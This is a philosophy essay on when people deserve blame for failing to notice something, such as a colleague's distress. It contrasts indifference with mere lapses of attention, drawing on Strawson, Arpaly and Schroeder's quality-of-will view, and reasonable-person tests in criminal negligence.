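# Blame for Failing to Notice: Mere Lapses of Attention and Lack of Moral Concern

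## Failing to notice, and what blame requires

People often do harm because they fail to notice something they could have noticed, such as a stop sign or a friend's unhappiness. Moral philosophers disagree about when a person deserves blame for such a failure. Some hold that she deserves it only if the failure shows that she cares too little about other people. Others hold that absentmindedness or misjudgment can be enough, even in someone who cares as much as she should. The disagreement belongs to the part of the theory of moral responsibility that deals with what a person must know, or be able to know, before others can rightly hold her to account.

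Joan, who is usually talkative, has lunch with a colleague. She leaves her food alone, and when the talk turns to the weekend she says only that she got through it. Anyone paying attention would see that something is badly wrong, and a kind question would lead her to ask for the help she needs. In one version of the case, the colleague is Colin, who notices nothing because he does not care how Joan is. In the other, the colleague is Ruth, who is fond of Joan and would have put everything else aside if she had noticed the state Joan was in. But Ruth spends lunch thinking about a fault in a spreadsheet and does not take in the remark. In both versions, Joan goes home without help and has a much worse week than she needed to have.

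Colin and Ruth miss the same sign, and Joan suffers the same harm. Colin seems easy to blame, but Ruth's case is harder. She let Joan down, and would probably say so herself, but nothing seems wrong with her attitude to Joan. Do both of them deserve blame, and if so, on the same grounds?

### Blame, responsibility and punishment

The kind of blame relevant here is the kind that only responsible agents can deserve, because it is appropriate to hold them to account. Brink and Nelkin (2024) distinguish it from the kind involved in blaming the weather for a road closure. Following the philosopher Gary Watson, many writers call the relevant sense "accountability". A person who forgives gives up this kind of blame, but she still thinks that the other person caused the harm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in *Blame* (2014).

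Philosophers disagree about what blaming someone consists of. R. Jay Wallace ties it to resentment, indignation and, for one's own wrongs, guilt. George Sher objects that people can blame the emperor Nero for burning Rome without feeling anything towards him. Defenders of the emotional account can answer that such people only judge Nero to be blameworthy. The question about Ruth does not depend on this dispute, because it is about the blame she deserves, whether or not anyone feels it. A person is blameworthy for an act or omission when she is a fitting target of moral blame for it, including resentment, indignation and her own guilt. "Fitting" works as it does with other emotions. Fear fits what is dangerous, and a person can fear something harmless, or fail to fear something dangerous, without changing whether it is dangerous.

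Blameworthiness in this sense does not settle whether anyone should blame the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame lists several things that can make it inappropriate to blame someone who is blameworthy. The blamer may have too little evidence, or may have recently done the same thing. The reaction may be disproportionate, as when someone ends a friendship over one forgotten birthday. Angela Smith adds the case of a wrongdoer who is already reproaching herself and trying to change, so that others may have no reason to reproach her too. Ruth could easily be in that position by the evening. That would not show she wasn't blameworthy, since her self-reproach is fitting only if she was.

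Being responsible is a wider notion than being blameworthy. *Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a responsible agent as one with certain powers and capacities, which normal adults may have and very young children generally lack. Such an agent can be responsible for good conduct as well as bad. A responsible agent can also cause harm without being blameworthy for it. If a man flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect, he has caused the explosion but may well not be to blame. Philosophers agree that Colin and Ruth are both responsible agents, but disagree about whether Ruth is blameworthy for this particular failure.

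Someone can be blameworthy without being liable to punishment. Philosophers often take blameworthiness to bring some liability to sanction. According to the same entry, this is one reason they have written so much more about blame than about praise. But a sanction can be as slight as a cold reply, whereas punishment in the ordinary sense requires a justification and someone with the authority to impose it. Nobody would think of fining Colin for his behaviour at lunch, however much he deserves Joan's resentment.

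Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible means asking whom to punish or reward in order to change how people behave. On that view, it could make sense to hold Ruth responsible simply because a telling-off would make her more attentive. Nearly everyone who writes about the present question rejects this approach. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, they think praise and blame are fitting only as responses to something about the person or what she has done, and that the good effects of blaming her don't make blame fitting.

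### Unwitting omissions and mere lapses

An unwitting omission is a failure to do what one should, by someone who is unaware at the time that she is failing. Colin and Ruth both commit one, since neither realises that the person across the table is in distress. In *Ignorance, Revision, and Commonsense*, Clarke calls the broader category unwitting wrongful conduct, which includes acts as well as omissions. He thinks it is far more common than wrongdoing in full awareness, and he distinguishes two kinds of ignorance behind it. A person may be unaware of the facts that make her conduct wrong, or she may know those facts but fail to see that they make it wrong. Ruth's ignorance is factual. She knows that one should not ignore a colleague in trouble, but she does not know that Joan is in trouble.

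Clarke describes three everyday ways in which factual ignorance comes about. A person can fail to see something, fail to think of something they know, or forget something they intend to do. Ann, driving an unfamiliar route, is watching the road but also thinking about her work, and has just solved a problem that had bothered her for days. She runs a stop sign she never saw and kills a passenger in another car. Bob lets his eight-year-old son take the dog out alone, and it does not occur to him that the dog has been aggressive towards other dogs several times before. The dog gets away from the boy and badly bites a neighbour and her dog. Carol always means to turn off her hot plate after breakfast, but one morning she forgets, and it starts a fire that destroys her roommates' belongings.

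None of this is simply bad luck. Clarke contrasts Ann with Bernard Williams's truck driver, who is driving legally when a child runs out in front of him. No one could reasonably have expected the driver to do anything to prevent the accident. But people do reasonably expect Ann to see stop signs and stop at them, so her conduct, unlike his, fell below a standard.

A mere lapse is a failure of attention, memory or judgment that does not come from too little concern for others. The second condition matters because a lapse and a lack of concern can look the same from outside. Clarke says that Carol is generally considerate of her roommates' interests and is not a careless person. He is less explicit about Ann and Bob, and a reader who suspects that Bob did not think about the dog because he cared little about the neighbours is imagining a different case. The story stipulates that Ruth's failure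 is a mere lapse, while Colin's failure is not one.

### Blame that goes back to an earlier choice

Unwitting conduct can be blameworthy when the person's ignorance results from a decision she knew to be wrong. Clarke takes an example from Gideon Rosen's work, in which a clinician gives a patient blood of the wrong type. The chart and the label on the blood together show the mismatch, but she has not looked at them. In one version, she knows she is required to make a final check of both and decides not to bother. She is unaware of the danger when she starts the transfusion, but blame for the transfusion can derive from blame for that decision. Cases like this are easy to explain and have to be set aside before considering the hard ones.

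Philosophers use the term "tracing" for this way of explaining blame for a present failure by an earlier culpable choice that led to it. They call the blame for the earlier choice direct and the blame for what followed from it indirect. Tracing extends blame to only some of the later effects of a bad choice. The strictest version requires that the clinician was aware, when she skipped the check, that skipping it might leave her ignorant of something important. Other versions require only that she could reasonably have been expected to be aware of that risk.

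Ruth's mind wandered to a problem with her spreadsheet, and she had no warning that this would matter. Tracing would settle her case if, for example, she had instead decided to spend lunch on the spreadsheet while knowing that Joan was in a bad way and would need watching. By stipulation, no earlier culpable choice explains the failure in this case or the ones ahead. So if the person is blameworthy, it is for the lapse itself or for something in her that the lapse reveals.

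Philosophers usually treat control and awareness as conditions of responsibility, and Ruth seems to have lacked both when she missed the sign. She could not decide to respond to a sign she had not noticed, and she did not decide to stop paying attention. If she is not to blame for some earlier choice that led to the lapse, it is hard to say when she could have been expected to do better.

Even so, in everyday life we do not automatically excuse such people. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a babysitter who forgets what an infant is allergic to and feeds her that food. Without some special excuse, the babysitter seems blameworthy, and merely not having the allergy in mind does not seem to be such an excuse. Some philosophers therefore relax the awareness condition to count knowledge stored in memory, even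 when the person is not thinking of it. That would cover the babysitter, who knew about the allergy, but not Ruth, who never learned that Joan was in distress.

### Strawson on resentment and excuses

Much of the modern discussion starts from *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture that P. F. Strawson gave to the British Academy in 1962. Strawson (1962) asked whether determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, would undermine moral responsibility if it were true. He thought both sides of the debate had neglected the familiar fact that people care a great deal about what others feel and intend towards them. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, he observes, it may hurt just as much as if he did it "in contemptuous disregard of my existence" or out of a wish to injure me. But in the second case I will generally feel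 a kind and degree of resentment that I won't feel in the first.

Strawson calls resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and their relatives reactive attitudes, meaning reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in what they do. These attitudes rest on a demand for some degree of good will or regard, and the form of regard demanded varies between relationships. We feel resentment when we are injured ourselves, indignation on behalf of others who are injured, and guilt when the demand falls on us. Strawson thinks the three belong together in human life, and that a man who resented injuries to himself but never felt indignation about injuries to others would strike us as abnormal, a kind of "moral solipsist".

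This lets him explain why ordinary excuses work. He sorts them into two groups. The first includes pleas such as "He didn't mean to", "He hadn't realized", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative". These differ a good deal, but none suggests that the person excused is an inappropriate target of resentment in general. They show that he could have caused this particular injury while having the regard for others that people demand of him. Pamela Hieronymi, in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), sums up such cases with a slogan she admits is imperfect, "the will was not ill".

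Pleas in the second group, such as "He's only a child" or that a man is deeply deranged, change how people see the person. People then tend to move towards what Strawson calls the objective attitude, in which they think about managing, treating or training someone rather than quarrelling with him. No one would offer such a plea for Colin or Ruth, who are ordinary adults, so any excuse either has must come from the first group.

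The obvious excuse is "I hadn't realized," which is true of both Ruth and Colin. On Strawson's account, though, it excuses someone only if it shows that the harm was compatible with proper regard. In Ruth's case it seems to show this. Colin failed to realize because he was indifferent, so his plea, though true, gives Joan no reason to resent him less. A real strength of the account is that it explains how the same ignorance can excuse one person and leave another fully open to blame.

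It is less clear that Strawson's account acquits Ruth. His example compares a helper who treads on someone's hand by accident with people who do so out of contempt or malice. It doesn't include someone who does so because he was daydreaming, which is the kind of case in dispute. Strawson also leaves open how much attention a demand for regard includes. If Joan may demand, among other things, that her friends keep an eye on her, then Ruth fell short of that demand despite her affection. And in a footnote Strawson allows that a person with a good excuse may not have had quite the attitude that others demand, as long as he didn't have one that they forbid. The claim that only the quality of a person's will can make him blameworthy is stronger than the claim that resentment responds to it, and needs its own argument.

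### The main answers

Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy, often called volitionists, hold that people are to blame for a wrong only if it traces back to something they did while consciously believing it to be wrong. On this view Ruth is not to blame, but it seems that Colin isn't either, unless at some point he knowingly did wrong in a way that led to his failure at lunch. The volitionists accept that people deserve blame much less often than most of us suppose, or at least that we can seldom be confident that they deserve it.

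On capacity views, also called capacitarian views, by contrast, a person can be blameworthy for not using an ability to notice or respond that she had. Clarke argues on this basis that people like Ann, Bob and Carol can be directly blameworthy. Sher also thinks that people can be responsible without awareness, but he grounds this responsibility in how a lapse arises from the person's own psychological make-up. Others ground it in intellectual vices such as arrogance or incuriosity, and some combine several grounds.

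On the quality-of-will view, a person is blameworthy for an act or omission only if it shows ill will or too little moral concern. Ruth is therefore not blameworthy if her failure really was a mere lapse. Moral concern is caring, for its own sake, about what in fact makes acts right or wrong. Nomy Arpaly, who defends the view with Timothy Schroeder, also calls this concern good will. Moral indifference is the absence of moral concern. It differs from ill will because a person of ill will is moved by the very thing that makes an act wrong. Colin doesn't want Joan to suffer, but her suffering carries no weight with him, and on this view that is enough to make him blameworthy for failing to notice it.

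## How too little concern leads a person not to notice

On the quality-of-will view, Colin deserves blame for missing Joan's distress because he did not care about her. Anyone who holds this view has to explain how a lack of concern leads to a failure to notice, and why people should blame someone for a failure caused in this way.

### Concern, indifference and ill will

Two people can do equally wrong things and deserve different amounts of blame. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, compares someone who is rude to her colleagues because she has just had terrible news with a genius who is rude to hers because she thinks nothing of "lesser minds". The genius deserves more blame, which Arpaly explains by saying that the genius responds less well to moral reasons. Arpaly uses "moral reasons" to mean whatever features of an act in fact make it right or wrong, and she leaves it to others to say what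 these features are. Ingram, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Klutzy*, applies her theory to criminal negligence and describes the theory as a module that one can attach to whichever theory of right and wrong turns out to be correct.

Arpaly treats responsiveness to moral reasons, moral concern and good will as the same thing, and she takes it to be an intrinsic desire, meaning that the person wants something for its own sake. In one of Ingram's examples, a niece shows moral concern by visiting her sick uncle in hospital because she wants to cheer him up. She would not show it if she wanted to cheer him up to get an expensive Christmas present.

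The desire must also be for what really makes acts right, whatever the person believes about morality. Arpaly imagines an extremist, Ron, who thinks that killing is not wrong in general but that killing a fellow Jew is. He would like to kill Tamara, and holds back only because she is Jewish. Ron wants to do the right thing and does it, but he deserves no praise, because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong. Huckleberry Finn, by contrast, believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but finds that he can't, because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself. On Arpaly's reading, Huckleberry deserves praise even though he thinks he is doing wrong. By the same reasoning, Colin's blame depends on whether Joan's welfare matters to him, and a sincere belief that colleagues should look after each other would not clear him.

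Arpaly explains blame with the example of Jeanne, who says something rude to Joseph and hurts his feelings. If Jeanne comes from a place where people say "shut up" all the time and has never met anyone who minds, the hurt is an accident and she is not to blame. If she wants to let off steam after a long day by saying whatever comes into her head, and it is obvious that her words will hurt him, she is blameworthy, because the prospect of hurting Joseph should have stopped her and didn't. She is even more blameworthy if she is rude because she enjoys making people suffer.

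Wanting to let off steam is harmless in itself, but when Jeanne does it at Joseph's expense, she shows moral indifference. Wanting someone to suffer conflicts with morality by its nature, and acting on that desire shows ill will. Arpaly holds that, other things being equal, ill will makes a person more blameworthy than indifference does for the same wrong. But she allows that an indifferent person can be worse than one with ill will. Someone indifferent enough to kill for profit, for example, is much worse than someone who likes to unnerve his subordinates.

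How much blame an indifferent person deserves depends on how much indifference the wrong reveals, and Arpaly measures this by how much concern doing the right thing would have taken. Being charitable takes more concern in the middle of great sorrow than on a good day, so a grieving person who fails to be charitable reveals less indifference than a cheerful one and deserves less blame. As an extreme case, Arpaly considers people who did not hide Jews from the Nazis. One could say that morality required them to hide Jews, but that doing so took such rare concern that a person who failed showed hardly any indifference.

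None of this requires a person to have chosen to ignore a moral reason. Ingram points out that this matters for unwitting omissions. The legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan argue that culpability requires control, and that people have no control over a risk they are unaware of. Ingram thinks anyone who grounds blame in choice or self-control will struggle to answer them. Arpaly doesn't ground blame in either. She thinks people respond to reasons all the time without deliberating, as a walker does when she changes course to avoid a tree. If someone can respond to a reason without deciding to, it is natural to think he can also fail to respond without deciding to.

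### Why people notice what they care about

Someone who fails to respond to a moral reason may have seen it and cared too little to act on it, or may not have seen it at all. Arpaly thinks the first is more common. Her example is Mary, who knows that she will break a promise and cause distress if she doesn't send back a friend's book. But it is freezing outside, and Mary wants to finish the novel she is writing. She cares enough to feel guilty but not enough to go to the post office. By contrast, a mother who runs her grown son's life is blind to the moral reason against it if she cannot grasp what is wrong with doing so, even after people have repeatedly explained paternalism to her.

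It can be hard to tell a lapse of attention from a lack of concern. Arpaly mentions the familiar question of whether a spouse doesn't see the dust on the floor or doesn't care about it. Often it is a bit of both, because the two failures are connected. A person who cares little about morality may give some things less thought than a more concerned person would, and so become worse at perceiving other people's feelings and imagining herself in their place. The quality-of-will view depends on this connection between concern and noticing to account for Colin's case.

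It rests on a more general claim about what caring is like. Arpaly gives three signs of how much someone cares about a thing, and calls them only modestly reliable. The first is motivation. The more a person cares, the more it takes to stop her acting for the sake of what she cares about. The second is emotion. Someone with a good deal of moral concern tends to be distressed by the thought of doing wrong and gets angry when she reads about atrocities. The third is cognitive. A bird lover will notice a bird on a roof when someone with no interest in birds might not, and a person who cares about morality likewise notices morally relevant things that others miss. Arpaly's examples are a joke that could offend someone and a person's signs of distress, which are what Colin fails to notice.

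The bird lover is a good example because she notices the bird without trying. She has not resolved to check roofs for birds, and she might not be able to say why she looked up. The bird is salient to her, meaning that it stands out, in a way it isn't to her companion. If concern for other people works like this, Joan's untouched food would have stood out to a man who cared about her, even if he had never decided to watch how much she ate.

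Still, noticing something doesn't prove that a person cares about it. A retired gamekeeper may go on noticing birds out of habit long after they have begun to bore him. A swindler who lacks moral concern may be very quick to see that someone is distressed, because distressed people are easier to cheat. Failing to notice doesn't prove a lack of concern either, since even a devoted bird lover will miss a bird while she is looking for her keys. Arpaly allows for this by saying that people notice what they care about "other things being equal".

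### Desire as a state of the reward system

Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) offers a theory of desire that could explain why caring affects attention. On this theory, an intrinsic desire is a brain state that commonly causes urges to act and feelings, and also affects attention and learning. The urge to act, which people often take to be the desire itself, is only one of its effects.

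More exactly, it is a state of the reward system. As the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains, this system makes people form new intrinsic desires for things they find rewarding, as when someone tries an unfamiliar food and afterwards wants it. In humans and many other animals, it is the mesolimbic dopamine system. Rewards usually give pleasure but don't have to, since addicts can badly want a drug when they neither get nor expect any pleasure from it. Wanting Joan to be well for her own sake therefore means that one's reward system treats her being well as a reward. Arpaly and Schroeder admit that this does not sound much like desire as people ordinarily think of it. Their defence, as Koi summarises it in *Review of In Praise of Desire*, is that the system does the jobs people associate with desire, including producing action, pleasure and displeasure, and directing attention.

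A friend of Joan's might come to notice how she is doing in roughly this way. Because her welfare is a reward for him, he learns the signs of it over the months, such as that she talks a lot when she is happy and goes quiet when she isn't. Since these signs bear on something he wants, they come to draw his attention, so he looks up when she is silent over lunch. Colin's reward system does not treat Joan's welfare as a reward, so he has had little cause to learn the signs, and even if he knows them, nothing he wants makes them stand out.

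The theory also allows for Ruth's case. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that intrinsic desires cause their effects commonly but only "contingently", so a person can have a desire at full strength even when one of its usual effects is missing. Someone with a bad cold still wants his dinner guests to have a nice time, though he feels no pleasure when they arrive. Similarly, Ruth can want Joan to be well as much as any friend does, even on a day when that desire fails to draw her attention away from a spreadsheet. If caring consisted partly in noticing, her case would be harder to describe without contradiction.

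Koi finds the evidence for the reward theory of desire robust but not conclusive. Arpaly and Schroeder support the theory by pointing out that people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs the dopamine system, lose their motivation to act. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that this may show only that desires need the dopamine system to lead to action. Some desires, such as those that come from judging what would be best, could still originate elsewhere. If so, some moral concern might not be a state of the reward system, and might affect attention by another route or not much at all. Arpaly's account of blame does not depend on the reward theory, since in *Moral Worth* she declines to choose a theory of desire and relies on the three signs alone. But without the reward theory, she would have less to say about why noticing is one of those signs.

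### How a failure to notice can manifest indifference

Ingram assumes that people deserve blame for what they do, and that criticising their character is a separate matter. So Colin's indifference makes him blameworthy only if it is linked to this particular failure. Arpaly and Schroeder's definition of blameworthiness specifies such a link. Under this definition, a person is blameworthy for a wrong action to the extent that the action manifests ill will or moral indifference, which it does when the ill will or indifference rationalises it.

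A desire rationalises an action when the desire and the person's beliefs together give her a reason for it, and she acts because of that reason. A desire can cause an action without rationalising it. Ingram takes two examples from Arpaly's book *Merit, Meaning, and Human Bondage* (2006) that show the difference between causes and reasons more generally. A woman called Nicola may be sad because a winter in the Arctic has left her short of light, or because the evening news has shown her how much sexism there still is. Both moods have causes, but she is responding to a reason only when the news saddens her.

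The definition works well for ill will. Montminy (2021), in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, imagines Fernanda, who detests her colleague Violeta and teases her cruelly. Her desire to hurt Violeta is her reason for the teasing. The definition fits indifference less well, because the absence of a desire does not give anyone a reason to act. Suppose a man tells a friend that he has too much work to come to her sister's baby shower, when he actually wants to see a film. His wish to see the film rationalises the lie. His indifference plays a part only because no concern for the friend stopped him. One can stretch the definition to cover this, since he did something for a reason and overrode a reason against it. But Colin's failure to notice Joan's distress was not something he did for a reason. It served none of his aims, and nothing he believed and wanted gave him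 a reason for it.

Arpaly and Schroeder could try to find Colin's indifference in a related action. He kept eating, talked about himself and went back to work, and he did each of these for reasons. But his ignorance already explains why he did them. A man who cared deeply about Joan but thought she was fine would also have finished his lunch and gone back to work. If Colin's indifference shows anywhere, it shows in his failure to realise that she wasn't fine, so we still have to explain how he came to be ignorant.

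A more promising idea is that noticing can itself be a response to a reason. Nicola's sadness at the news is a response to a reason even though it is not an action, so such responses include more than what people do on purpose. Arpaly also thinks that people take in a good deal without being aware of it. Huckleberry constantly picks up evidence that Jim is a full person, though he never reflects on it. Perhaps Colin took in the full plate and the flat remark in this way but was unmoved by them, when a friend would have started to wonder. If so, he failed to respond to a reason that he had, in some sense, already perceived. But this works only for signs he took in. A man so uninterested in his companion that he never looked at her plate would escape blame, which seems wrong. It would also be odd to say that his indifference rationalised the failure, since at most it left him without something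 that would have made sense of paying attention.

The alternative is to stop requiring rationalisation for failures to notice and to require instead that indifference explain the failure. Arpaly's earlier writing supports this reading best. She says that people who care little about morality may become less competent at perceiving others' feelings. This describes a cause and its effect, since these people aren't incompetent for a reason. The same is true of the bird lover, and of the effects on attention that Arpaly and Schroeder attribute to desire.

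Their example of Victor also fits. Victor is a professor who does not know that he is prejudiced against students who wear their baseball caps backwards, and he gives a student an unfair grade because he remembers him wearing his cap that way. Montminy observes that Victor's good will towards the student may be stronger than his ill will, so that he would correct the grade at once if he saw that it was unfair. His ill will affected how he saw the essay, rather than outweighing a better motive as Fernanda's did. Montminy concludes that manifesting a bad will must be a very different process when a person knows she is doing wrong than when she doesn't.

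Gunnemyr and Touborg, in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2023), develop an explanatory link of this kind. They start from the idea that a person is blameworthy for an act, omission or outcome when her poor quality of will causes it in the right way. They apply this to someone who forgets his best friend's birthday because he doesn't care enough, and to someone who plans a weekend's golf without considering a visit to his injured daughter in hospital. Either person can be blameworthy without having had a reason for forgetting.

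Gunnemyr and Touborg define a causal process in a way that lets an absence be part of one. They consider a man who sees a child struggling in the water and walks on because he can't be bothered to help. His staying on the beach exerts no force on the child, yet it seems to be among the causes of the drowning. Their definition therefore doesn't mention force or energy. Suppose that a set of conditions, all present at one time, together guarantee a later event given the laws of nature, and that they would not guarantee it if any one of them were left out of the set. Each condition is then connected to the event by a causal process, provided that a chain of such guarantees links them through the times in between. Colin's lack of concern can be one of these conditions.

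A connection of this sort is not enough to make something a cause. A woman called Selma has flowers that would have lived if the Queen of Sweden had watered them, but no one would say that the Queen caused their death. Gunnemyr and Touborg add that a cause must make a difference compared with the alternatives that are relevant in the context, and the Queen's watering the flowers is not one of them. A stranger at the next table may care about Joan no more than Colin does, but the stranger's caring enough to keep an eye on her isn't a relevant alternative either. Colin's caring that much is relevant because he is her colleague and is having lunch with her. This seems right, but it means that picking out the cause already relies on some view of who ought to care about whom.

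"The right way" is harder to define. Suppose Colin's sister rang him that morning and shouted at him for caring so little about Joan. He came to lunch so shaken that he took nothing in, and a kind man in that state would have missed the signs too. Colin's indifference caused him to miss them, and if he had cared about Joan, his sister wouldn't have called and he would have noticed. Yet his failure doesn't seem to manifest indifference. Gunnemyr and Touborg require the poor will to concern what makes the outcome bad. On their view, a vandal who broke an elderly couple's window only to upset them is not blameworthy for the husband's fatal heart attack. That requirement doesn't obviously exclude the phone call case, since Colin was indifferent to Joan herself.

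The best way to exclude it is probably to return to salience. Ordinarily, Colin misses the signs because he lacks the concern that would have made them stand out. After the phone call, he misses them because he is upset, and by the time he sat down, concern would not have helped him notice them. This approach gives a better account of manifestation for failures to notice than rationalisation does. But it requires either amending the definition in *In Praise of Desire* or restricting it to actions and supplying another for unwitting omissions.

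### What follows for mere lapses

On this account, Ruth deserves blame for missing Joan's distress only if ill will or too little concern explains why she missed it. By stipulation neither does, so she deserves none. The same holds for any mere lapse, including one that kills someone. Arpaly thinks the gravity of a wrong affects how much blame a person deserves, but only when ill will or indifference explains the wrong.

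Even if people notice what they care about, Ruth's absorption in the spreadsheet need not mean that she cared about it more than she cared about Joan. Arpaly's distinction between how much a person cares about something and how strongly she feels about it at a given moment suggests why. When Arpaly is thirsty, she says, she feels her desire for a soda much more intensely than her concern for her friends, though she cares more about her friends. Similarly, an unsolved problem can absorb a person even when she cares more about other things. Besides, Ruth never weighed the spreadsheet against Joan's distress, because she did not know about the distress.

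This answer assumes that how much a thing occupies someone's attention can differ from how strongly she desires it, and a dispute about addiction suggests that not everyone will accept this. People tend to think less badly of a parent who leaves infants in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine than of one who does it to watch a football match. Arpaly and Schroeder explain this partly by saying that an addict's cravings are out of proportion to the strength of his desire. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews disagrees, and thinks that strong desires simply take up more and more attention when they go unsatisfied. If the reviewer is right, what occupies a person's mind is better evidence of what she wants than Arpaly's example of the soda suggests. Even so, we would learn much less about Ruth from one lunch than from how she has treated Joan over the years.

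Few people are as clear-cut as Colin or Ruth. A man may care a fair amount about a colleague, but less than he should, and miss a sign he would have caught if he had cared a little more. Arpaly's way of measuring indifference gives sensible results in these cases. It takes a great deal of indifference to miss someone sobbing across the table, and hardly any to miss a slight change in her voice after a sleepless night. Arpaly also holds that distraction can reduce blame without removing it, as when a man absently pockets someone else's pen.

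The case that indifference can make a failure blameworthy is good, but the case that nothing else can, apart from ill will, is weaker. Arpaly bases the second claim on a comparison with praise. Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is profitable, does the right thing by accident and earns no moral credit for it. She says it "stands to reason" that something similar holds for people who do wrong. But the parallel is not exact, because only good will earns praise, whereas a person can deserve blame without any ill will, just by lacking good will. If lacking something can be enough for blame, a critic can ask why it has to be concern, and why lacking the attention that Ruth was able to give would not also be enough. Ruth is also not much like the version of Jeanne who had never met anyone who minded "shut up". That Jeanne had no way of knowing that she would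 hurt Joseph, while the signs of Joan's distress were in front of Ruth throughout lunch.

### Whether the account needs a knowledge condition

Montminy argues that the quality-of-will view needs a condition about knowledge, though philosophers who hold the view often state it without mentioning what the person knew. He uses a case of Neil Levy's in which a grandfather gives a child, Betty, peanut butter for lunch. No one has told him that she is allergic to it, and she ends up in the emergency room. The quality-of-will view can explain why he is not to blame, because he would have been just as ignorant however much he had cared about Betty. Colin, by contrast, would have realised that Joan was in trouble if he had cared about her. Montminy's condition is that a person is blameworthy for an unwitting wrong only if she should have known that she was doing wrong, in the sense that she would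 have known if she had had an appropriate quality of will.

Defenders of the quality-of-will view already accept that a person's indifference must explain her ignorance, and this condition follows from that. If she would have been ignorant however much she cared, then, at least in simple cases, her indifference doesn't explain her ignorance. Defenders can therefore agree with Montminy without adding a separate ground of blame, though they can no longer say that knowledge has nothing to do with blame. Some of them go much further. Montminy cites Michael McKenna, who suggests that a person is blameworthy only for what she knows to be wrong, which would excuse Colin as well as Ruth.

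Montminy usually says that if Colin had cared, he would have known that his act was wrong, but allows that he could instead have known the facts that make it wrong. The second version fits Arpaly's view better. Huckleberry responds to Jim's being a person even though he believes he ought to turn Jim in, so someone can act from good will without any correct belief about right and wrong. The fact that matters at lunch is that Joan is in distress.

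The condition also involves a person's abilities, because caring affects what someone notices only if there are signs to notice and she can read them. A bird lover who has lost her sight will not see the bird on the roof, and a man who has never been able to read feelings in people's faces might miss Joan's distress however fond of her he was. The quality-of-will view still gives abilities a smaller role than the capacity view does. Colin's ability to read the signs helps to explain why caring would have led him to notice. Ruth could read them just as well, but on the quality-of-will view that ability is no reason to blame her.

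## Testing whether a lapse came from lack of concern

Colin and Ruth are easy to tell apart because we know from the story what each of them cares about. In real life, people have to work out whether someone who missed something would have noticed it if she had cared more. Arpaly describes two men who absently pocket a pen. John wants a pen while he is having a heated argument with a colleague about the Dow Jones index, and he pockets the colleague's pen from the desk, hardly aware of what his hands are doing. If he had been paying attention, his moral concern would have stopped him. Tim takes a pen in the same distracted way, but he would have taken it even if he had been paying attention.

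Arpaly holds that Tim is as blameworthy as if he had knowingly taken the pen, and that John is less blameworthy. As Ingram explains her reasoning, a person's relevant beliefs and desires are more likely to influence what he does when he is paying attention. John's distraction kept his concern from having its usual effect, so his act reveals less indifference than a deliberate theft would. Tim had no such concern for the distraction to interfere with.

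But John isn't necessarily blameless. Ingram suggests that someone less selfish, or more concerned about the owner, would have left the pen alone even in the middle of the argument. If so, John's concern is only strong enough to stop him when he is paying attention, and he deserves some blame for taking the pen. But if even a very considerate person would have pocketed it in those circumstances, John's act was a mere lapse. To find out which is true, we have to ask what John would have done if he had been just as distracted but more concerned, because knowing that attention would have stopped him doesn't settle it.

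That change matters for Tim too. Suppose the argument was so absorbing that anyone would have pocketed the pen. Tim would still have stolen it deliberately if he had been paying attention, but his disregard for other people's property made no difference this time. Blaming him as much as a deliberate thief would mean blaming him for the kind of man he is. Criminal lawyers face a similar problem, because a guilty state of mind must be connected to the guilty act, not merely present in the same person. The legal scholar Ken Simons tests for this connection by asking what would have happened if things had been different. Sarch argues in *Knowledge, Recklessness and the Connection Requirement Between Actus Reus and Mens Rea* that such an approach faces serious problems, and some of the difficulties below suggest why.

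### The comparison person

Criminal negligence is, roughly, liability for taking a serious and unjustifiable risk without being aware of it. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would have been aware of the risk. But a reasonable person is careful as well as considerate, so this standard can convict someone who clearly cared about others but was careless. *The standard of the reasonable person in the criminal law* counts this among the most serious objections to the standard, along with the objection that it convicts people who could not have done otherwise.

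It is also unclear how closely the reasonable person should resemble the accused. The drafters of the Model Penal Code, a model for American criminal statutes, deliberately left the question to the courts. In *Defining the Reasonable Person in the Criminal Law*, Vitiello (2010) examines four classic self-defence cases and concludes that the courts have not answered the question consistently.

The legal theorists Antony Duff and Peter Westen both hold that lack of concern is what makes a negligent person culpable. For Duff, someone can be culpable for a risk he didn't notice if his failure reflects indifference to other people rather than a mental or physical frailty. He applies this to a man on trial for rape who sincerely but wrongly believed that the woman consented. The man is culpable if holding that belief and acting on it showed a lack of proper respect for her rights. Ingram gives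 an example in which the man's contempt for women caused his honest mistake by keeping him from even considering whether she consented.

Westen proposes a test for whether the accused disregarded the interests that a criminal statute protects. The jury imagines someone who has every physical, psychological and emotional trait of the accused but fully respects those interests, and asks what that person would have thought or felt on the occasion. Ingram adapts the test by imagining a comparison person who shares all the agent's traits and circumstances but has adequate moral concern. The agent is blameworthy if and only if the comparison person would have noticed the risk, because only then does his lack of concern explain why he didn't. The jury must judge how much concern is adequate, but it may not lower the level to suit the accused.

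At the lunch with Joan, Colin's comparison person would have noticed Joan's distress. Ruth already cares about Joan as much as she should, so her comparison person is Ruth herself, who did not notice it.

### Which traits stay and which go

Ingram's main example is C.D. Pepsi, who owns a petroleum refinery. Pepsi is diabetic and has a poor memory. One morning, when he is also short of sleep because he drank coffee after dinner, he and his subordinates meet and decide to lay off a quarter of the staff in the kerosene department. It doesn't occur to him that this will put the remaining workers in serious danger. An explosion later kills five of them.

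The comparison person is therefore a tired, forgetful diabetic who cares properly about the workers' safety. Ingram thinks the jury should convict Pepsi if this person would have asked what the layoffs meant for the workers and so discovered the danger, but acquit if the demands of his diabetes would have distracted him from asking.

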